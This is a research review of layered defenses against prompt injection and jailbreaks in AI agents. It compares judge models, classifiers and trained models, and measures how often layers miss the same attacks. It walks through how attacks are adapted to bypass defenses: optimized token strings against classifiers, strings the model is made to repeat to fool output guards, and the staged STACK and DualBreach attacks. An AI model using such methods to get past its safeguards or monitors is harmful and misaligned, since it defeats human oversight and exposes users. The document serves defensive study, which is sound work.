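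Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same poisoned input, one that carries out the user's task and one that follows the injection. It adjusts the weights to make the first response more likely relative to the second. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against it in 96% of cases. Among successful cases, the training raised the median number of attempts from 14 against ordinary Llama to 37.

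Nasr and colleagues blame the fixed attacks in the training data. They think the history of image classifiers shows that training makes a model meaningfully robust only if the attacks are optimized against it during training, and even then only to the kinds of attack used. Guo and colleagues' method optimizes attacks in this way, which may be why their model held up better against human attackers. But no one has run the same attacks on both models, so the comparison is loose.

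Developers can also mark a text's source by adding a learned signal for its rank to the model's internal representation of each token. The signal isn't text, so an attacker can't type it into an email. However, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the signal mainly changed how readily a model refused, and did less to improve how accurately it resolved conflicts.

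### Judges of proposed actions

A judge model used as an output check receives the proposed action, usually along with the user's request and sometimes with the whole conversation. It returns an approval, a veto or a score. Seeing more of the conversation helps it tell whether the action makes sense, but also exposes it to more of the attacker's text.

Guo and colleagues gave everything to their judge, a second copy of the trained GPT-5 Mini that scored from 1 to 5 how well the first copy's response respected the hierarchy. With the judge in place, human attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks (19 of 268) instead of 11.7% (31 of 265). If the judge made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The judge also slowed the trained attacking model's progress. On fixed attacks, though, adding safeguards like this to the trained model improved its robustness only a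 little and sometimes reduced it, and also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

MELON, another of the twelve defenses, compares actions instead of asking for a judgment. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason for it, so MELON flags the tool output as containing an injection. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defense. When the attacking program was given the design, it wrote injections that instructed the model to ignore them if its task was a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

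Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which Google announced in December 2025, takes the opposite approach to Guo and colleagues' judge. The main model, called the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action. The Critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Parker writes that the Critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a page can't poison it directly. If the Critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try a different plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

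This isolation largely answers Popa's worry about AI critics, because text written for the Critic on a web page should never reach it. To influence the Critic, an attacker has to make the planner propose an action whose description looks acceptable.

An attacker could still reach the Critic through the planner. Parker acknowledges that the planner is inherently vulnerable to injection, and the planner proposes the actions that the Critic judges. If the description of an action includes free text, such as the body of a message, an attacker may be able to get words into it. Parker's post doesn't list the fields that the Critic sees, so it is hard to tell how much an attacker could pass to it this way.

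The attacker may not need to deceive the Critic with words. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an injected note on the page gives the wrong account number. Paying the bill is what the user asked for, and the evidence that the account is wrong may be on the page, which the Critic can't see. Parker concedes that the Critic has less context, but argues that it also has a simpler job. It can catch an agent that does something unrelated to the task, but it is less suited to catching a corrupted detail within the right task. It also doesn't obviously help against a false summary like the one Barracuda reported.

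The Critic's veto also gives information to a planner compromised by an injection, because the planner gets feedback and another chance to propose something the Critic will accept. Google may limit how useful this is to an attacker, but the post gives no success rates for the Critic, with or without adaptive attacks. Chrome also uses a variant of the Critic to decide which new sites the agent may visit, so an attack that the Critic misses could weaken the limits on sites as well.

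### What happened when attackers adapted

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, ran an early test of this kind. They put eight defenses around two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense. The attack adds a string of tokens to the injected instruction and changes the tokens step by step to make the model more likely to call the attacker's tool. Where the defense was a classifier, the string also had to make the classifier's verdict come out harmless. When the classifier and the agent split text into tokens the same way, the program minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

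joint loss = α · attack loss + (1−α) · detection loss

With α = 0.5, both goals counted equally. A trained classifier flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Across 100 test cases, the adapted attacks had a success rate above 50% against every defense on both models. Before adaptation, the rate had been as low as 12% for Vicuna and lower for Llama.

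On 16 longer cases from AgentDojo, the attack did less well. It succeeded in nine cases with no defense, seven with a warning in the prompt, and five with a language model as a classifier. Zhan and colleagues suggest that long conversations make the attack string harder to optimize. The models tested are also old and small, and real attackers rarely have full access to an agent's weights.

Nasr and colleagues used larger models and mostly worked without such access. Their search program asks a language model for new injections, runs them against the defended agent, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch, for up to 800 attempts per case. Their reinforcement-learning attack also updates the weights of the model that writes the injections, and a gradient attack optimizes individual tokens as Zhan and colleagues did. The results were as follows:

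| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source in the prompt | Search | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | 95% or more |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
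| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Search | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
| MELON | Compares tool calls across two runs | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

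The classifier rows are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these numbers, because the benchmarks and models differ. A search rate is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, so it is much higher than the chance that a single email succeeds. Against the classifiers, the program also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider emailing a stranger's assistant would usually get much less feedback.

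More than 500 people also attacked some of these defenses in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 cases that both the competitors and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%, but this compares a crowd with one run of one program. Of the three people who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. Most individual submissions failed, and a few pairings of model and defense in the wider competition had a success rate of 0.0%. For a product that many people attack, the crowd's combined result is the relevant one.

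Some of the search tests put a classifier in front of a model trained against injections. The search succeeded in 64% of cases with PIGuard in front of MetaSecAlign, and in 61% with PIGuard in front of ordinary Llama. The training added no visible protection once PIGuard was in place, at least against an attacker with 800 attempts.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defense and in 47% to 81% with one. PIGuard did better than the other classifiers on every model, with attack success rates between 49% and 71%, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks, as described earlier. Nasr and colleagues expected a bigger budget to raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

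The attacker's strength matters a lot in such tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defenses on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defenses against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks on them succeeded at most 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues achieved much higher success rates, and different models may account for part of the gap.

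*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Sooner or later, the attacker beat all the defenses in which the model had to protect itself. The defense that held up best was a filter in ordinary code, not a learned layer. It checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result supports code filters only against leaks of known secrets, which code can search for much more easily than it can recognize a payment to the wrong supplier.

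Newer models resist human attackers much better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether these models reject injected instructions because of their source or only because they are harmful, they built 100 cases in which the injected goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's vital signs while the user was booking a tutoring session.

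The attacker was a swarm of AI agents in several teams. Each agent proposed injections, saw how they scored, and shared notes and its best attempts with the others. The swarm could reliably make models follow the injections, including models that had previously seemed robust, and more capable attacking models succeeded more often against every target. The Gemini models ran without Google's usual protections around them, so this tested only one layer. The same models might still refuse an openly harmful instruction, but an attacker can sometimes divide a harmful task into steps that are harmless on their own. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

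### What the learned layers may have in common

The attackers in these experiments mostly defeated learned layers one at a time, but the layers share some features that could make them fail together. The following are candidate common causes, and it takes tests on identical attacks to establish whether they matter in practice:

- **The same input text.** A text classifier, the agent and a judge that sees the whole conversation all process the attacker's words, so one passage can try to influence all of them. A probe doesn't process the text itself, but it depends on activations that the text produces in the agent. Chrome's Critic avoids direct exposure, though it still depends on what the planner proposes.
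- **Similar pretrained models.** Guo and colleagues' judge was a copy of the model it judged, and Google built both Chrome's planner and its Critic with Gemini. Zhan and colleagues used each agent's own model as a classifier. Vicuna followed 56% of the original injections and detected only 34% of them, while Llama followed 9% and detected 72%. In that test, the agent that most needed a good classifier got the worse one. This doesn't show that the agent and the classifier failed on the same attacks.
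- **Overlapping examples of known attacks.** Developers train classifiers on published injections, and Google also trains Gemini on known attacks. If the collections overlap, a technique missing from one may be missing from the others. Tests that draw on the same collections would not reveal the gap.
- **Sensitivity to the same framing.** Injections that posed as routine procedure, such as a confirmation email that had to go out before the assistant could show a guest list, worked against prompt defenses and several classifiers. The search program wrote a separate injection for each defense, however, so success with the same style doesn't prove that a single text would pass them all.

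## Whether learned layers miss the same attacks

Learned layers might miss the same attacks for several reasons. Yang, who devised the measure of equivalent layers, tested whether they do by running pattern rules and judge models on the same set of proposed agent actions.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang used 1,119 actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud permissions, each labelled allow, warn or block. He measured misses on the 560 actions labelled block. Each layer judged the proposed action alone, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. The results therefore apply to output checks, not to input classifiers or the agent's own resistance to injections.

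One of the five layers used fixed rules, consisting of 174 text patterns. The other four were judge models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The judges all followed the same basic prompt to rate each action on five kinds of risk and then return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". A "review" verdict sends the action to a person.

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% (29 actions) got past both. If their misses were independent, only about 1.1% (6 actions) would have. When one judge let a dangerous action through, the other did too about half the time. The rules were slightly less accurate than either judge and missed 13.4%. But only 1.3% (7 actions) got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

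These figures treat a review verdict as a catch. Yang also reports a strict count, which treats it as a miss because nothing has stopped the action yet. Some of the stacks compare as follows on the strict count:

| Stack | Missed by every layer (of 560) | Equivalent layers | Minimum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
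| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Any two judges together were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules plus any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. The median failure correlation was 0.43 between judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. On this count, the rules plus any one judge let through fewer actions than all four judges together.

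A likely reason is that pattern rules and trained classifiers have different weaknesses. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on detecting prompt injections, notes that pattern rules are precise about known attack wording but fail when an attacker paraphrases it. Trained classifiers cope better with paraphrase but raise more false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks.

Three of the four judges came from Anthropic, so Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, including 1.26 for its pair with the OpenAI judge. Two Anthropic judges were worth about the same, so using another vendor's model did not make the judges measurably more independent.

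### Why a more accurate layer may add nothing

Yang next counted how many actions an extra layer caught after three judges had all missed them. He added up the results for all four ways of choosing three of the four judges, so the same action can count more than once. On the strict count, the rules caught 86 such actions and the fourth judge caught 22.

He then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but left the number of extra catches at 86. Nearly all of the actions the new rules caught were already blocked by all four judges. By contrast, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions on its own but caught nine that the judges had missed.

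The pack caught fewer than 20 new actions, so better rules might well help elsewhere. But a developer who chose layers by their individual miss rates would have added the pack and gained nothing from it on these actions.

### Unfamiliar actions

The 1,119 actions came from three collections, and the rules had an advantage on two of them. The developers tuned the rules on the first collection. They wrote the second later and added a rule whenever one of its actions exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. The third collection covered cloud identities, databases, software packages and other areas that the rules weren't written for, and the rules missed 52.9% of its dangerous actions (46 of 87).

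A layer with that miss rate helps only modestly, even if it is independent. If a judge misses 10% of attacks, about 5% would still get through after adding the rules. The third collection is too small to show whether the rules remained more independent of the judges than the judges were of each other.

Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts collected by another research team. On the strict count, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On his scale, where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on his own collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

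The rules and judges therefore still overlapped less than the judges did with each other, but they were no longer nearly independent. Most of the overlap between rules and judges disappeared when Yang compared scripts of similar difficulty. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, and it is a bad sign for defenders because attackers look for hard inputs.

### Counting actions sent to a person

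GPT-5.5 returned a review verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 3 for the rules and 2 to 17 for the Claude judges. If a review verdict counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. It missed 9.8%, about as many as the others, if a review verdict counts as a miss.

Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by the choice of count, although some only became weaker or stronger. Each time, counting reviews as catches favored GPT-5.5. For example, it appeared to add 21 catches to those of the three Claude judges, but 8 of these were reviews. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge also seemed more independent than pairs of Claude judges, but about half of that difference disappeared under the strict count.

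Counting reviews as catches also changes how the kinds of stack compare. Only 5 actions then get past all four judges, fewer than get past the rules combined with any single Claude judge. The right count for a product depends on whether someone checks the escalated actions and rejects the dangerous ones, and Yang had no data on that.

### How much the study establishes

Very few actions got past both the rules and the judges, so a correlation near zero does not show that they fail independently. Yang tested independence with the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a rule miss when the judge also misses by the odds of a rule miss when the judge succeeds. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Before collecting the final verdicts, he decided to accept independence only if the data put the ratio between 0.5 and 2 with high confidence. None of the four pairs passed after he corrected for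 testing several at once. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02 when reviews counted as catches. He concludes only that he detected no association.

Pooling the three collections probably also makes the rules and judges look more independent than they are. The rules did worst on the unfamiliar actions, where the judges did comparatively well, which can hide a tendency to miss the same actions within each collection. The pooled odds ratios are between 0.7 and 2.2. Adjusting for the collection raises them to between 1.7 and 4.0, though none differs significantly from 1.

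It is also unclear why the judges overlap so much. Yang scored the difficulty of each action by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on which layers set the score and how he counted reviews. He also found that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once less often than ordinary commands did, but this is weak evidence because very few disguised commands got past two judges.

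Yang compares his results with an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of jailbreak defenses, which reported a similar amount of overlap. The current version no longer supports much of a comparison, because the overlap between any two defenses is not clearly greater than the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the undefended model.

The judges' overlap was more stable than their accuracy. Anthropic's service answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8, and usually only a field in the log showed the switch. Yang also repeated the test with every model version fixed, using older versions of Sonnet and Opus and the same Haiku. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5, but pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers on the strict count. A developer's measurement of a hosted judge's miss rate may be wrong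 a month later, but the judge's overlap with other judges may change less.

Yang built the rule system he tested, and all three main collections came from his project. He published the verdicts and most of the analysis code, and he lists seven conclusions he withdrew, including the claim that rules and judges are independent. Nobody else has repeated the study yet. No attacker in the study adapted to the layers, and an attacker who knows the rules' patterns can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. The rules would add no protection against that action, no matter how independent they had looked on the test actions.

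### Shared errors across models and vendors

Studies of ordinary question answering also find that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

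Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more, even when from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying a second model from a different company may therefore add less diversity than the brand names suggest.

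The finding makes shared blind spots more plausible, but a developer can't use these percentages to estimate how many attacks two judges will both miss. Two judges that miss the same attack always agree, because letting an attack through is the only way to be wrong about it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether the similarity grows as models improve. Their measure adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will agree on many answers simply because both are right:

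similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. A similarity of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend. These were openly available models from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not have continued.

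Goel and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that make mistakes like its own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same one. A judge built on the same model as an agent might therefore approve the agent's errors. However, neither team tested injections, and following an injection is a different kind of error from getting a chemistry question wrong.

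The closest parallel to a stack of judges is Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

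effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)·average φ)

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average φ of 0.39, the result is 2.18 effective votes. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different families barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli found similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a task where judges chose the better of two responses.

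The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote or better, but this result doesn't carry over to a defense stack. One objection is enough for a stack to block an attack, whereas in a vote, several judges with the same blind spot can outvote one that is right. The best of Kohli's judges was wrong on 28% of the sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. If these errors were missed attacks, the nine judges would count as about 2.6 of Yang's equivalent layers. Together they would catch many attacks that the best judge missed, but they would also produce the false alarms of all nine.

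Difficulty explains only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges in Kohli's analysis, but 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses in Yang's. Much of this difference may come from how they measured difficulty. Kohli used how much the human annotators disagreed, while Yang used the errors of other layers, most of them models. A sentence that is easy for people but confuses most models counts as easy in Kohli's analysis but would count as hard in Yang's.

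Errors in the answer key can also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions on a test of more than 12,000. Some of this agreement on wrong answers arose because the test itself was flawed. Similarly, if a tester labels a harmless action as dangerous, every good judge will appear to miss it.

### Injections that work on several vendors' agents

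Two studies of prompt injection tested whether an attack that works on one company's agent also works on another's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

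*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern with older models. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the strongest model, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, and 90% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.7, so they were roughly a subset of those that worked on weaker models.

If guard models follow this pattern, a weaker guard from another vendor will catch little that a strong agent misses. But in the competition, at least 19% of the attacks that had beaten a robust model failed on another one. Both studies also tested models as agents, and a model used only to detect injections might recognize one that it would have followed as an agent.

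### Detectors that catch different attacks

Studies of antivirus software provide some of the older evidence that combining detectors can work. In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues sent 1,599 malware samples, collected over 178 days, to 32 antivirus products. Their analysis suggested that using more than one product would significantly improve detection. The products used their vendors' own signatures, which are closer to pattern rules than to judge models. Separately compiled signatures can have different gaps, so the result supports combining detectors that draw on different collections of known attacks. It offers less support for combining general-purpose models that learned from similar text.

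Two learned layers also greatly reduced successful prompt injections in one test. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combines PromptGuard, the small text classifier that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search usually defeated, with a larger model that checks for signs that an injection has redirected the agent. On AgentDojo, the pair reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the share of completed user tasks fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. The pair worked on these prewritten attacks, but only attack-by-attack results would show how much the two layers overlapped.

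The clearest evidence that learned detectors can complement each other comes from jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compares a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of its size, on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Anthropic's models. Each detector's threshold was set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so none could score better simply by blocking more.

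The probe's scores correlated less with those of the larger classifier than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only modestly.

The probe and the classifiers were trained on much the same examples, and the probe's training labels came from another text classifier. Overlapping training data therefore doesn't always make detectors miss the same attacks. The difference in their inputs probably mattered more, since the probe used the protected model's activations while the classifiers processed the text separately. Kale and Vishwanath's result for prompt injection also supports this explanation, since their improved probe caught most of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

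However, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the average on the same exchanges they used to test it, which tends to overstate the result. They also report correlations between scores but not the share of attacks that both detectors missed, so the pair can't be expressed as a number of equivalent layers. And averaging the scores doesn't give each detector a veto, so an attack that one detector would have blocked can pass if the other scores it as very likely to be harmless.

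In the version Anthropic built for production, the probe monitors every conversation and passes only about 5.5% of them to the text classifier. This saves computation but gives up some of the benefit of combining the two.

People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An earlier two-stage system without the probe had five in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report the lower rate as an improvement, but the earlier system's rate would predict about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. The difference between 1.7 and one is too small to show that the probe made the system harder for adaptive attackers to beat.

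## Attacks built to pass several layers at once

Overlap measured on a fixed collection of attacks covers only existing ones, but an attacker who knows how a stack works can write a joint attack, one built to pass two or more of its layers. Researchers have published three designs. In a staged attack, the attacker finds a separate piece of text to defeat each layer and joins the pieces into one input. In a combined-objective attack, the attacker revises a single text until it does well against both the classifier and the model. In a whole-pipeline search, the attacker tries texts on the assembled system and uses only the final response to choose what to try next. The best-documented experiments used jailbreaks, so their results apply only partly to injected emails.

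### Precedents with images

The same question came up around 2017 with adversarial images, pictures with small changes that make an image classifier give the wrong label. Several teams had proposed adding a detector to reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they examined. One of their attacks treats the classifier and the detector as a single larger classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". The attacker then runs the usual optimization on the larger classifier, aiming for any wrong label except "adversarial".

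*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defenses could add up to a strong one. The researchers attacked two defenses whose designers had chosen the parts to work well together, and a third that combined three separately developed detectors. An attacker who adapted to each defense could beat it with only small changes to the images.

Text is harder to optimize than images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in whichever direction helps the attack, but can only change a word by replacing it with another. The image results showed that combining detectors doesn't guarantee strong protection, but because of this difference, they didn't show how much effort a joint attack on text would take.

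### A staged attack on three layers

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a defense with three learned layers and then attacked it in *STACK*. An input classifier checks the user's question, the model Qwen3-14B answers or refuses, and an output classifier checks the answer. Both classifiers are Google's Gemma 2, prompted with examples to answer "yes" or "no". The output classifier receives only the answer, so a trick in the question can't reach it directly. To favor the defender, the team set thresholds at which the classifiers wrongly blocked 15% of harmless questions, far more than most products could tolerate.

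The main test set was ClearHarm, a collection of questions about weapons that have no innocent reading. An attack succeeded only if a judge model found that the answer wasn't a refusal and gave it full marks for being specific and convincing. Three existing jailbreak methods, each with many attempts per question, had these success rates:

| Attack | Method | Model alone | With both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
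| PAP | Rephrases the question persuasively (40 attempts) | 99% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the question and nests it in another task (200 attempts) | 100% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | Makes random changes to spelling and capitals (1,000 attempts) | 62% | 0% |

A developer who stopped testing here would wrongly think the stack was nearly perfect. Even in these tests, the result depended heavily on the classifier. With Meta's Llama Guard 4 in place of Gemma 2, PAP still succeeded on 84% of the questions.

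None of the three methods takes the classifiers into account. STACK does, assuming that the attacker can only send complete requests to the system but can tell which layer refused. Products may reveal the layer through differently worded refusals or faster responses from earlier layers.

The attacker starts with PAP's rephrasings, which get the model to answer, and then looks for a string of tokens that makes the input classifier accept them. In each round, a program changes the string slightly and tries the new versions on 16 questions. The classifier only accepts or rejects each attempt, so the program uses the share accepted as a graded score to improve. Using many questions also produces a string that works on questions the program hasn't tried.

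The output classifier is harder to reach because the attacker never sends it anything directly. The attacker therefore instructs the model to repeat a second string before it answers. The program improves this string by checking whether the output classifier blocks the result. This stage has to come last because the attacker learns nothing about the later layers from a request that the input classifier rejects.

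The finished prompt contains the string for the input classifier, the instruction to repeat the other string, and the rephrased question. McKenzie and colleagues ran four complete combinations, and the best succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm with 40 rephrasings per question. The searches used 507 hours on H100 chips, worth about $1,000, not counting the considerable cost of earlier trial runs.

The classifiers still provided some protection. PAP succeeded on 99% of the questions against the model alone, and the attacker lost more than a quarter of those successes when the prompt also had to get past the classifiers. Part of this loss came from the STACK prompt's extra strings, which made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant. Because of them, the prompt worked less well than PAP even with the classifiers removed.

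The team also tried a version for attackers who can't tell which layer refused. They trained the strings on a substitute stack, with classifiers built from a different model and a much simpler prompt, and then used them on the original. This took 15 hours of computing, worth about $30, and succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm. To save time, the team chose the strings that worked best on the target's individual classifiers, so the attack wasn't fully blind. In principle, an attacker could compare pairs of strings on the whole stack instead, but that would take more attempts.

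The transferred attack also depended on how the output classifier worked, because the attack's second string was effective only at the end of an answer. Many products check an answer while the model is still writing it, and a classifier that does this would process the harmful text before it reached the string.

McKenzie and colleagues' summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), notes that the models were probably much smaller than those in commercial systems. However, the team also found vulnerabilities in two commercial models of the time, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking their layers separately. The developers fixed some of these vulnerabilities.

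### Reaching the output check through the model

The idea of making the model repeat a string came from an earlier attack. In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) attacked a model whose answers were checked by a guard model before the user saw them. They first searched for a short string that makes the guard judge any answer as harmless when the string comes before it. Then they added a few example exchanges to the prompt, with every answer starting with that string. Language models tend to continue a pattern, so the model started its own answer with the string too.

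With GPT-3.5 as the guard, the success rate of PAP against Llama 2 70B fell from 66% to 0%. Adding the repeated string raised it to 80%, even though the attackers had no access to the guard and had found the string using four smaller open models. This was higher than the rate with no guard, probably because the example exchanges also made the model more willing to answer. The test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so it was more lenient than the one for STACK.

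McKenzie and colleagues point out that an input classifier can block PRP's strange-looking prompt. In a later comparison where Meta's Llama Guard 3 screened the prompts, PRP succeeded on none of the questions in two of three test sets. It succeeded on 36% to 50% of the questions in the third set, but Llama Guard 3 accepted 57% of those questions without any attack. An input classifier and an output classifier together can therefore stop attacks that one alone would miss, as long as the attacker prepares for only one of them. STACK works because it includes a separate string to get past each classifier.

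### One text for the guard and the model

The comparison comes from *DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025), which optimized a single prompt against a guard and a model together. Like Zhan and colleagues' attack on agents defended by a classifier, it minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, one for each layer. The guard loss is high when the guard classifies the prompt as unsafe. The model loss is high when the model is likely to refuse and unlikely to begin a compliant answer.

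The calculation needs access to the internals of both systems, so the attacker runs it on substitutes. The attacker uses an open model in place of the target model. If the guard's internals are hidden, the attacker sends it 1,100 to 1,600 varied texts and trains an imitation on its verdicts. The texts don't repeat one harmful request, so they are less likely to look like an attack.

Before any of this, a language model receives the harmful answer that the attacker wants and suggests an innocent-looking question that might produce it. This rewriting turns out to matter most. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 behind Llama Guard 3 on three sets of harmful questions, with these average success rates:

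| Attack | One try | Up to 40 tries |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50% | 88% |
| DualBreach, rewriting only | 56% | |
| DualBreach, full method | 61% | 94% |

The optimization added only about four percentage points to what rewriting achieved alone. With 40 tries, PAP, which ignores the guard, did nearly as well as the full method. These results are good evidence that one text can pass both layers, but they only weakly support the claim that an attacker needs a combined objective to find it.

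On one of the test sets, Huang and colleagues also used the same guard to check GPT-4's answers as well as the prompts. With this extra check, DualBreach's success rate fell from 91% to 90%, and its average number of tries per success rose from 2.2 to 3.2. PAP's success rate fell further, from 80% to 67%.

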